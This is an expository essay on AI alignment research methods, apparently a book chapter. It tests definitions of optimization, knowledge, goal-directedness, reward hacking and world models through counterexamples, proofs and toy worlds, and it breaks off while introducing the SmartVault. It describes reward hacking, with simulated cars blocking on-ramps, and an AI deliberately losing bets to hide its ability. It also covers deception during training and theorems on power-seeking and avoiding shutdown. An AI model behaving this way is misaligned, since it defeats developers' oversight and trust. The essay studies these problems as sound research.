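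| System | Is it optimizing? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but a barrier can stop it |
| The same ball with a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom | Yes, more robustly | The robot can lift the ball over a barrier |
| Growing tree | Yes | It keeps growing toward full size after losing a branch |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one of them changes where they come to rest |
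| Water in a capped bottle | No | It only stays where it already is |

The capped bottle doesn't meet the definition because its set of target states is no smaller than its basin of attraction. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and if someone takes a drop out, it has no tendency to go back in.

A person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but the essay doesn't say whether the liver itself is an optimizer. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A tree can't be divided into an optimizer and something it optimizes either. Its DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, so the DNA alone isn't the optimizer.

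This deals with the counterexamples but doesn't fully serve Filan's purpose. He wanted to know whether a particular piece of code is an optimizer, and according to the essay, such questions don't always have an answer. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that both avoids the counterexamples and can be checked against a system's inner workings.

The new definition also has counterexamples. A program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation, without making a series of estimates. Programmers would still call this optimization, but the definition seems to exclude it because the answer will be wrong if someone overwrites a number halfway through. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thought the definition was too broad for discussing AI risk, because it leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing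 in advance which one it is in. If the definition doesn't require learning, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions.

### Four definitions of knowledge

A ball rolling downhill, a computer finding a square root and a team building a house all reach a target despite disturbances, but only the team does so by accumulating knowledge. Flint thought the accumulation of knowledge might be what sets agents apart from other optimizing systems, and tried to define it in a 2021 sequence of posts.

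Flint imagined a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to one part of it and says that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asked what physical facts would make this true. He wanted conditions that were both necessary and sufficient, and that didn't take "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. Anything that steers the future toward a goal had to count as accumulating knowledge.

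His first definition was that knowledge accumulates in a region if the region increasingly resembles the world around it, as when a ship's crew draws a map of a coastline. But this wrongly excludes the same map stored in a computer, where the pattern of electric charges looks nothing like a coast.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the map is encoded. Suppose a computer searches the container for an object equally likely to be in any of eight places. Once it records the location, its memory has 3 bits of mutual information with the object's position, whatever format it uses. But a rock orbiting the Earth also meets this definition. Light from the Earth alters the rock at the subatomic level, so the rock gains an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but Flint denies that this is knowledge.

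To exclude the rock, Flint proposed that the third definition count only the information in a digital abstraction layer. Such a layer groups a system's physical states so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but a programmer needs to know only whether the cell is "high" or "low". DNA has four such groups, the letters A, C, G and T, so each letter holds two bits. Counting only the information in these groups leaves out the faint traces of light on the rock.

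*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* uses a computer that stores every image from a video camera as a counterexample to this definition. The computer has at least as much information about its surroundings as one that uses the images to build a model. Flint accepts that the recorder has some knowledge, so the error is in ranking it at least as high as the computer with the model. Building a model from the images adds no new observations, so it can't increase mutual information with the outside world. A robot vacuum that replaced a year of video with a sophisticated model of human psychology would know less by this definition, but its owner would have more reason to worry.

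A reader also found a mathematical mistake, which Flint conceded. The definition uses the mutual information between the groups in one region and the physical state of the whole system, including that region. That state determines the groups, so the mutual information is just the uncertainty about which groups will occur. A computer that filled a million blank memory cells with random bits would gain a million bits of "knowledge". Comparing the memory only with the world outside the computer would fix this, but then the definition couldn't cover a computer that studies its own circuits, which was one of the cases Flint wanted to include.

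Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, shifted the focus from information to its effects. As a system learns, its success increasingly depends on the world being the way it thinks it is. Suppose a computer has enough power to send one message to a satellite. Before it starts looking for the satellite, it has a reasonable chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is, but just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the satellite is where it expects.

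The test that Flint calls "kidnapping" involves moving an agent into a new environment without warning and comparing its performance with what it would have achieved if it had started there. The difference shows how much the agent had learned about the old environment.

Suppose a computer-driven go-kart sees a right turn ahead and plans for it, and someone magically replaces the turn with a left one. If the go-kart normally takes a left turn in 8 seconds but now needs 11, the difference is 3 seconds. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course. It takes 14 seconds either way, so the difference is zero. Adding a recorder that stores all its sensor data leaves the difference at zero, because the go-kart doesn't use the recordings. The test therefore handles this case, which was a counterexample to the third definition.

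The definition fails, however, when a ship's crew draws an accurate map of the coast but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated. One commenter didn't see a problem, since people who learn something and then die lose their knowledge. Flint answered that the ship must have had knowledge in order to lose it, but the definition implies that it never had any.

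Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, explained that people call the map knowledge anyway because they expect maps to be readable by someone nearby, even before they see anyone read one. The definition could therefore count knowledge that somebody could use, not just knowledge that somebody does use. But a physicist with unlimited time and perfect instruments could also use the traces on the rock, so the rock would count again. A definition that includes the ship and excludes the rock needs some limit on how much work a reader may do, and that limit is hard to set. Readers can answer fewer questions with a chemistry textbook than with the raw data behind it, but they can answer the useful ones with much less work.

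### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard looked for edge cases in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. In one case, the maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as a mouse doing its best to get cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure therefore counts any agent as goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

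The original paper already answers this objection, with a proof that a system can't be goal-directed toward a utility function it can't affect. At a fork in the empty maze, both branches have the same expected utility. Any model of a cheese-seeking mouse therefore gives each branch a probability of one half, and the score is

log(1/2) − log(1/2) = 0

Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. They are equal, but a mouse that flips a coin in an ordinary maze also scores 0, and the measure doesn't imply that that mouse wants cheese.

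The empty maze is a better example of the opposite error, because a hungry mouse that searches every corner wants cheese in the ordinary sense but scores 0. This could matter for safety, as Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. If a test gives the model no way to do this, the model will score 0 whatever it would do with more access. Its developers would have to test it in a simulated environment where the goal is within reach, just as one could put cheese back in the maze.

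Replacing the mouse with a stone is less of a problem. The stone has only one option, so it correctly scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the proof may cover this case, and suggest that the measure by Everitt and colleagues, which takes a system's abilities into account, might handle such cases. But that measure divides by the gap between the best possible and random performance, which is zero for a stone, so the result is undefined.

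Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. They say that whether the proof covers this case depends on how one formalizes it. If the utility is 1 for ending up in the black hole and 0 otherwise, the mouse can't affect the utility and scores 0. If the utility is higher for arriving sooner, and one route is shorter, the mouse's choice affects the utility and its score can be positive. These are different goals, so the different scores aren't surprising.

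The case of two mice looking for the same cheese is harder. Suppose mouse B sees mouse A moving away from the cheese. A may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell, and B's best move depends on which. If A is also trying to predict B, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, which a single-agent measure doesn't cover. Game theory can be used to calculate what each mouse should do, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

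A researcher can simplify the problem by observing how A behaves and treating A as part of B's environment. This gives a score for B against A's observed behavior, but doesn't show what would happen if A changed its strategy in response, which is a serious limitation for AI systems that deal with people and with one another. The measurement is still objective, just as the best opening move in chess is the same for every observer even though it is also too hard to calculate.

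### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can identify an agent's goal just by observing it. Their best argument is about how precisely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Would owning the legal rights to the cheese satisfy it? We can always add another detail, so observing the mouse will never single out one exact goal.

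But an experimenter can tell many of these goals apart. If the mouse loses interest when someone swaps the cheddar for cream cheese, it didn't want just any cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that gets cheese while searching only for something yellow, to show that a goal isn't always fully represented inside the system. An experimenter could use a piece of yellow soap to test whether the mouse is searching for cheese or for anything yellow. A safety researcher usually needs to know only whether a system has one of a few dangerous goals, not every detail of its goal.

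Rajcic and Søgaard also report an experiment on finding goals in a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same thing, but they concede that the choice of classifier may explain the result. The experiment is also weak evidence about larger systems, and it isn't obvious that a network has a goal just because it has learned to sort points into two groups.

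Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no single number for how goal-directed a mouse is, because the score depends on the chosen goal and causal model. That doesn't make the score a matter of opinion, since two laboratories that choose the same goal and model, and observe the same behavior, should get the same result. They may disagree about whether the model is good, but they can partly settle this by seeing how well it predicts behavior in new situations.

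Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without first deciding what the agents' goals are. But whether behavior counts as persistent depends on the goal. A mouse that keeps returning to one corner is persistent if its goal is to reach the corner, but not if its goal is to explore the maze.

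### Dropping, repairing or accepting

Someone who finds a counterexample can drop the definition, add a condition, or keep the definition and accept the odd result. Flint dropped resemblance when it couldn't cover a map in a computer's memory. He tried to repair the mutual information definition by adding the digital layer, which excluded the rock but ranked the video recorder too high.

A commenter called duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition and that all of Flint's supposed counterexamples are forms of knowledge. On this view, the rock contains knowledge of human affairs because anyone who examined its subatomic structure for long enough could learn about them. Someone who could examine it only as an ordinary object would learn what it is made of and where it has cracked, but nothing about people. How much knowledge the rock contains therefore depends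 on the level of detail at which one describes it.

Another commenter asked how anything could lack knowledge under this definition. The reply was that a rock always has some knowledge, but it lacks knowledge of a particular fact if nothing about the rock is related to that fact. This is consistent, and a physicist tracing where information goes might find it useful. It was no help for Flint, because the definition doesn't distinguish stored video from understanding.

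To repair the definition for that purpose, Duck_master then proposed calling knowledge "actionable" if its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. A piece of wood marked with the moon's position each night is a very simple representation, but it doesn't give anyone the power that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook is a complicated computer file.

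*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers who study the foundations of agency, is more willing to accept an odd result. Most attempts to define optimization include simple systems such as a ball rolling into a valley, which hardly anyone finds impressive. The researchers "bite this bullet" and count such systems as optimizers, with agents as a more interesting class among them. This works because they can still use the word "agent" for the cases they care about most. Accepting the odd result would be a poor response to the Go player, because a person trying to win is a central case that the definition should include.

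Adding a condition to a definition is most convincing when there is a reason for it besides the counterexample. "A system is an optimizer unless it is a bottle cap" classifies the cap correctly but doesn't explain why it isn't an optimizer. Requiring an optimizer to recover from disturbances also excludes the cap, and it separates trees from billiard balls and picks out systems that would be hard to stop.

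### Which cases count

Philosophers have long looked for counterexamples to definitions of knowledge. One traditional definition was justified true belief. But someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time without knowing the time. Philosophers proposed additional conditions, such as that the belief must come from a reliable process, and others soon found counterexamples to those. After decades of this, many became pessimistic about finding a satisfactory definition.

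Flint warned that without practical goals, "we end up in an endless maze of philosophical examples and counter-examples". His goal was to detect deception by AI systems. To deceive its developers during training, a system would first have to learn that it is in training. Flint wanted to detect that knowledge before the system acted on it.

That goal decides several of the cases. A definition that includes the rock is useless, because everything in the house would then know all about its owner. The video recorder matters less than a model of human psychology, so a definition that ranks it higher is unsuitable. The ship matters because a vacuum that has built such a model but not yet used it is in the same position as a ship with an unused map, and Flint would be concerned even if the vacuum never acted on the model.

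Duck_master suggested measuring a system's knowledge of abstract facts by what it is willing to bet on. Flint agreed that this is a good method when it is available, but pointed out that a deceptive AI might lose bets on purpose to seem less intelligent than it is. He therefore wanted a definition that someone could apply by examining the system's internals, without having to trust its answers.

Flint may have taken his ship example further than he needed to. He imagined a ship sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it, and insisted that its map is still knowledge. But if a vacuum were certain to be destroyed before it could use what it had learned, its owner would have nothing to fear from it. In practice, nobody can be certain of that, so the owner needs to know what the vacuum could do if it survived. A definition based on possible use would be enough for this, even if it didn't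 cover the doomed ship.

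## Proving what follows from a definition

A definition can give the right answer on every example anyone has tried and still be wrong, because people test only the cases that occur to them. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. A researcher who tries to prove one may discover that nothing satisfies the definition, that it is too strict to be useful, or that it describes something other than the intended concept.

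Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. As Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), this is much weaker than the result the theorem is known for, that whatever controls a system well must be a model of that system. The theorem's interpretation treats the policy as the model, but the policy may consist of doing the same thing in every state, so a heater stuck on one setting could count as a model of the house.

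A researcher can look for such faults as follows:

1. Find out whether anything satisfies the definition, and whether anything fails to.
2. Prove a consequence that nobody deliberately built into the definition.
3. Look for the least impressive system that the theorem covers, such as the stuck heater.
4. List the assumptions that the proof uses, and check whether the systems of interest meet them.

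### A definition of reward hacking that is too strict

Developers often train a system on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what they really want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

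J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the proxy and true reward functions. The two functions are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher J₁ can never lower J₂.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the second option has twice the true reward.

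The definition seems to handle these examples well as long as the robot can't choose at random. If it can, the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable, because the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. Cleaning just the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both functions. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

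Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment they consider, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. The second case is of little help, since a proxy that ranks policies the same way as the true reward simplifies nothing.

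The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

value = sum of (reward for an action in a state × how often the policy takes that action there)

Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 and 0.9. A robot that cleans each room half the time could switch to cleaning the attic 69% of the time and the kitchen 30%. Its true reward would fall from 1.00 to 0.99, but its proxy reward would rise from 0.95 to 0.96. A robot that can adjust its probabilities freely can make a trade like this whenever the two functions weigh the rooms differently, however slightly. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't rule out such trades, because these policies still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

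Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. In the proof, they gradually change the true reward function until two policies are about to switch order. At that point the two policies tie, and a reward function that creates ties without reversing the order of any policies is unhackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a missing condition. The simplest counterexample is a list of only two policies. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can agree, disagree or make them tie. A proxy that agrees gives the same ranking, one that disagrees makes the pair of rewards hackable, and one that makes them tie is constant. An unhackable proxy must therefore be constant or give the same ranking as the true reward. Longer lists fail in the same way if the policies' action frequencies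 all lie on one line. The oversight is minor, but it shows that edge cases are as useful for testing theorems as for testing definitions.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike, although a policy with a high true reward and a low proxy reward is usually harmless. A dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable merely because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore shows that this definition can't distinguish dangerous proxies from harmless ones when every policy is allowed, not that every proxy is dangerous.

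The definition remains useful for smaller sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two policies, the best one for a repaired reward function and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired function isn't hackable relative to that pair.

### Comparing a policy with a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer usually chooses a proxy by imagining some familiar behavior and picking a reward that tracks the goal under that behavior. Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

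This rules out some cases that shouldn't count as reward hacking. A system trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly, but its training reward was never a reasonable proxy. A system that ends up mediocre but still better than the base policy isn't reward hacking either.

In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among simulated human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps couldn't move. The true reward fell from about −2,300 for the base policy to about −57,000.

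The new definition also leads to a theorem about how to avoid this:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The correlation is r. χ², or chi-squared, measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. If the base policy spends half its time in each of two states and the new one spends all its time in one of them, χ² is 1.

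Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss. Correlation was a poor measure of leaked information, but here it gives a lower limit on the true gain, and the proof shows how quickly that limit falls as behavior changes.

Developers of chatbots commonly penalize a system for choosing different actions from the base policy. The theorem suggests also penalizing it for reaching different states. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a simulated insulin pump whose proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses differ little from the base policy at each step, but over time they take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The base policy had a true reward of −72,600. The trained policy scored −74,800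 with a χ² penalty on actions alone and −47,600 when the penalty covered states and actions together.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does, and the designer has to estimate r without knowing the true reward. The definition also depends heavily on the choice of base policy. If the base policy drives recklessly, a policy that drives slightly less recklessly doesn't count as reward hacking, however dangerous it is.

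### One condition with many consequences

Some theorems are encouraging. Researchers wanted to know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved or disproved. They listed several separate properties they wanted. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and the reasoner should notice patterns before it can prove them.

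*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces the list with a single condition. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a probability of 0.6 is a price of 60 cents. The condition is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

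Suppose the market kept pricing both a claim and its negation at 60 cents. A trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and would have to pay out $1, whichever was true. The trader could repeat this to make unlimited profits at no risk. So the two prices must add up to $1 in the long run.

Suppose that every claim in an easily recognizable series is true, but each takes a long time to prove, and the market keeps pricing new ones at 60 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next. The trader gains 40 cents each time and never has more than 60 cents at risk. The market can prevent this only if its prices for new claims eventually approach $1 before the proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the general argument: if an efficient method can find a pattern that the prices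 don't reflect, some trader can use it to make money.

The condition might have been impossible to meet, since the prices have to withstand infinitely many traders at once. *Logical Induction* proves otherwise by constructing an algorithm that meets the condition. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each of them budgets, and combines them into one trading firm. It then sets each day's prices so that the firm can't exploit the market. If any of these traders could exploit the market, the firm could too, so none of them can.

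The condition implies properties that researchers had wanted for other reasons, which is strong evidence that it captures something important about good reasoning. But these properties are mostly guarantees about the long run. The condition allows the reasoner's beliefs to be bad on any finite number of days, so it doesn't show that they are sensible on a particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

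### Applying a theorem about power to trained systems

Turner's work on power-seeking shows how a valid theorem can mislead people about real systems. Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which first appeared in 2019, defines an agent's power in a state roughly as how well the agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions.

Suppose a mouse at a fork can turn left into a single room or right into a hall that leads to two other rooms, and it has to stay in whichever room it enters. Each room has a random value between 0 and 1. The left room is worth 1/2 on average, while the better of the two rooms on the right is worth 2/3 on average, so the mouse has more power if it turns right.

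There are six ways to assign three different values to the three rooms, and each is a reward function. The best room is on the right in four of them, so turning right is optimal for two-thirds of these reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that, because of similar symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in many environments. Being shut down is often like entering the left room, because it leaves only one outcome.

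"Most reward functions" means most of the ways of rearranging the values, but developers don't choose a reward function at random. The theorem is also about optimal policies, which trained systems may not follow. If training has given the mouse a firm habit of turning left, it will turn left even if the best room is on the right. Turner later warned that the paper makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system is trying to get, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment.

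A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shows that the decision-maker doesn't have to be optimal for the result to hold. It is enough for it to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it toward other outcomes. In the example, a mouse that always seeks the worst room also turns right in four cases out of six. The mouse with the fixed habit isn't retargetable, because it turns left whatever the rooms are worth.

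Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained policies tend to seek power for most reward settings "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. This condition replaces an unrealistic assumption with one that researchers can investigate. The theorem doesn't establish whether, or how far, trained policies meet the condition, because that depends on training.

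### What "contains a world model" means

Richens and colleagues wanted to prove what the good regulator theorem had only seemed to prove. Researchers use the term "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators and learned simulators, among others. Richens and colleagues use it for any good approximation of the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. They show that someone can work out these probabilities from a sufficiently capable agent's choices alone. Their assumptions are:

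- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent always knows which state it is in and never acts at random.
- The agent accepts any goal made up of at most n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

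The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a mouse on an icy floor has a 0.75 probability of reaching the square on its right each time it tries. It makes 20 attempts, returning to the middle after each. Its goal is to declare correctly, with its first action, whether it will have "at most 14 successes" or "more than 14 successes". The chance of more than 14 is 0.62, so a perfect agent chooses that. If the threshold is 15 instead, the chance of more than 15 is only 0.41, so the agent switches to "at most 15". An observer can infer the probability of 0.75 from the switch at 15 out of 20, without examining the mouse's internal workings.

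For less than perfect agents, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.75, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, this is about 0.065. With 10,001 steps, it is about 0.0065. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

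They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about success rates, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can act at random and can't always tell which state they are in. The extended theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent.

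This is possible because the bets have no time limit. After placing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to know the odds when it chooses its first action, and it may achieve its goal without noticing. If the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the true state, it could sometimes be optimal without knowing how the world works.

The extended theorem requires δ to be below one-half because an agent that picks between two bets by flipping a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, even though its choices provide no information.

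The theorem still improves greatly on the good regulator theorem, because a stuck heater doesn't satisfy it. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent succeeds at these particular goals, which amount to questions about probabilities. An agent that answers them correctly must have information about those probabilities. To extend the result to an agent that is good at ordinary tasks, researchers would have to show that those tasks require the same information.

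### A published theorem that readers refuted

A proof can also be wrong. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* announced a theorem about information that appears in two places. Suppose two thermometers hang in the same city, and either one reveals almost as much about whether there is a heat wave as both together. Someone then draws a new verdict, "heat wave" or "no heat wave", with the probabilities supported by the second thermometer's reading alone. Intuitively, the first thermometer should still reveal almost as much about the new verdict as both do. Wentworth and Lorell claimed to prove that the gap between what one thermometer reveals and what both reveal could grow to at most nine times its original size.

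The proof measures error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It shrinks all the errors by making the interesting outcomes rarer, then replaces KL divergence with an ordinary distance that closely matches it when two distributions are nearly the same. The rest of the proof uses the geometry of straight lines.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were trying to improve the limit when they found a case where the error grew more than tenfold. Gillen was convinced it was a rounding error and spent a full day trying to trace it. They then confirmed the increase with more precise arithmetic and found the faulty step, as they explain in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. That step used an approximation that needs the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1. For example, shrinking 0.02 and 0.01 a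 thousandfold makes the difference between them tiny but leaves one twice the other.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and had also dismissed them as rounding errors. After checking the new example, they agreed that the proof was wrong and found cases where the error grew without limit. They thought it more than 80% likely that this was a fatal flaw for a large part of their theory.

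On October 31, Lorell published a repair, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which replaces KL divergence as the measure of error. KL divergence depends on which of the two distributions is treated as the true one. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in ten. The divergence is about 0.15 bits if the first is the true distribution, but about 2.5 bits if the second is, and this second value grows without limit as the outcome becomes rarer under the first distribution. One commenter suggested that the original theorem failed because its assumption gave little weight to outcomes that resampling could make common.

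The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. The new proof depends on its square root behaving like an ordinary distance, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The new theorem also covers the condition that the two thermometers are independent once the verdict is known.

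The theorem holds after the repair, but the definition of error remains in doubt. Lorell writes that the new measure looks "somewhat ad-hoc by comparison" and wants a better justification for whichever one they use. Someone who wants to know how many extra bits a wrong model adds when compressing data still has a reason to prefer KL divergence, and the new theorem doesn't provide the guarantee for KL divergence that the old one was meant to provide.

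### Relations between concepts

Theorems can also support a definition by relating it to other concepts, much as experiments support the concept of force by relating it to mass and acceleration. Wentworth thinks this evidence comes mainly from proofs for mathematical concepts, ideally with experiments as well.

If the same stretch of a spring gives a two-kilogram cart half the acceleration of a one-kilogram cart, the measurements of force, mass and acceleration support one another. If a hard pull permanently deforms the spring, its readings no longer fit the relation, which shows that its stretch was only a proxy for force.

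This is a test only if people can measure each quantity separately. If they define force as mass times acceleration, the equation holds whatever the carts do. Relations can also guide the search for definitions. Wentworth notes that it is much easier to work out what heat is once one has a clear concept of temperature.

*What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* sketches an example from research on abstraction, the study of which summaries of a complicated system are worth keeping. One definition selects information that is still relevant far away. The other selects information that many separate parts of the system contain. Both select a gear's overall rotation, which can be learned from almost any piece of the metal, and neither selects the rattling of individual atoms. The essay argues that the two definitions are mathematically equivalent. Their equivalence supports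 both, though less than if people with different aims had arrived at them independently.

A relation between two definitions also supports them less if it was easy to obtain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to systems that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. A model is exploitable if two policies rank in one order under the model and in the opposite order in reality. The paper proves that every such case has a corresponding case of reward hacking, in which the environment is accurate but a new reward function puts the two policies in the wrong order. This is weak support for either definition, since one can nearly always invent a reward function that reverses a given pair.

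A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, but it isn't a weighted sum of the probabilities in the model, because each move also affects where the agent can go next. The earlier proof about reward hacking therefore doesn't carry over to exploitation, and the paper needs a more general one. This proof shows that exploitation, like reward hacking, is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps less than it does with reward hacking, because some finite lists have no useful unexploitable model even under the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy. A designer who can tolerate small errors in the ranking of policies can still get a guarantee by limiting how far ahead the system plans.

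## Building minimal toy worlds

Real AI systems are so complicated that people often can't say what result a definition or method should give for them. A toy world is small enough for researchers to work out the right result by hand and check whether the definition or method gives it. The mouse on an icy floor was one example.

Mark Xu, who does theoretical research on AI alignment, first decides what should happen in a few real situations, then carries that judgment over to cases simple enough to write down completely. Xu recommends asking questions such as these:

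- Can you specify every detail, for example by writing the case as a logical circuit?
- Do two models of the same situation lead to the same answer?
- Do the rules that seem right for simple cases contradict one another when you combine the cases?
- If the toy problem turns out to be impossible, what structure does the real situation have that the model lacks?

The last question matters because a toy problem can be harder than the real one. No known method solves every timetabling problem quickly, but computers often produce real school timetables quickly because real schools have regularities that make the problem easier.

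Xu points out that making an idea more concrete with a realistic example can also make it less precise. With "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs", for example, nobody can say exactly which pictures count. Xu's artificial alternative is a sequence of 1,000 bits, each recording whether a random number is positive or negative. The numbers come from a bell-shaped distribution and may be correlated. A sequence is a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1. Anyone can check whether a sequence is a dog and calculate how common dogs are. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, about one sequence in a quadrillion would be a dog, so a researcher who wants more dogs has to correlate the first 50 numbers.

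Conway's Game of Life is a ready-made toy world. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Some patterns behave like objects. A glider has five living cells and moves one square diagonally every four steps. Suppose an AI predicts the grid cell by cell, and someone asks it whether there is a glider in the top left corner. A short program can find the right answer from the cells, even if the AI has no concept of a glider. Xu calls an example set in the Game of Life a small breakthrough for research on getting AI systems to report what they know, because it gave the researchers at least one case where they knew precisely what they wanted.

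### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce that research problem with a toy scenario. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond, using many sensors and devices for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI does it in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
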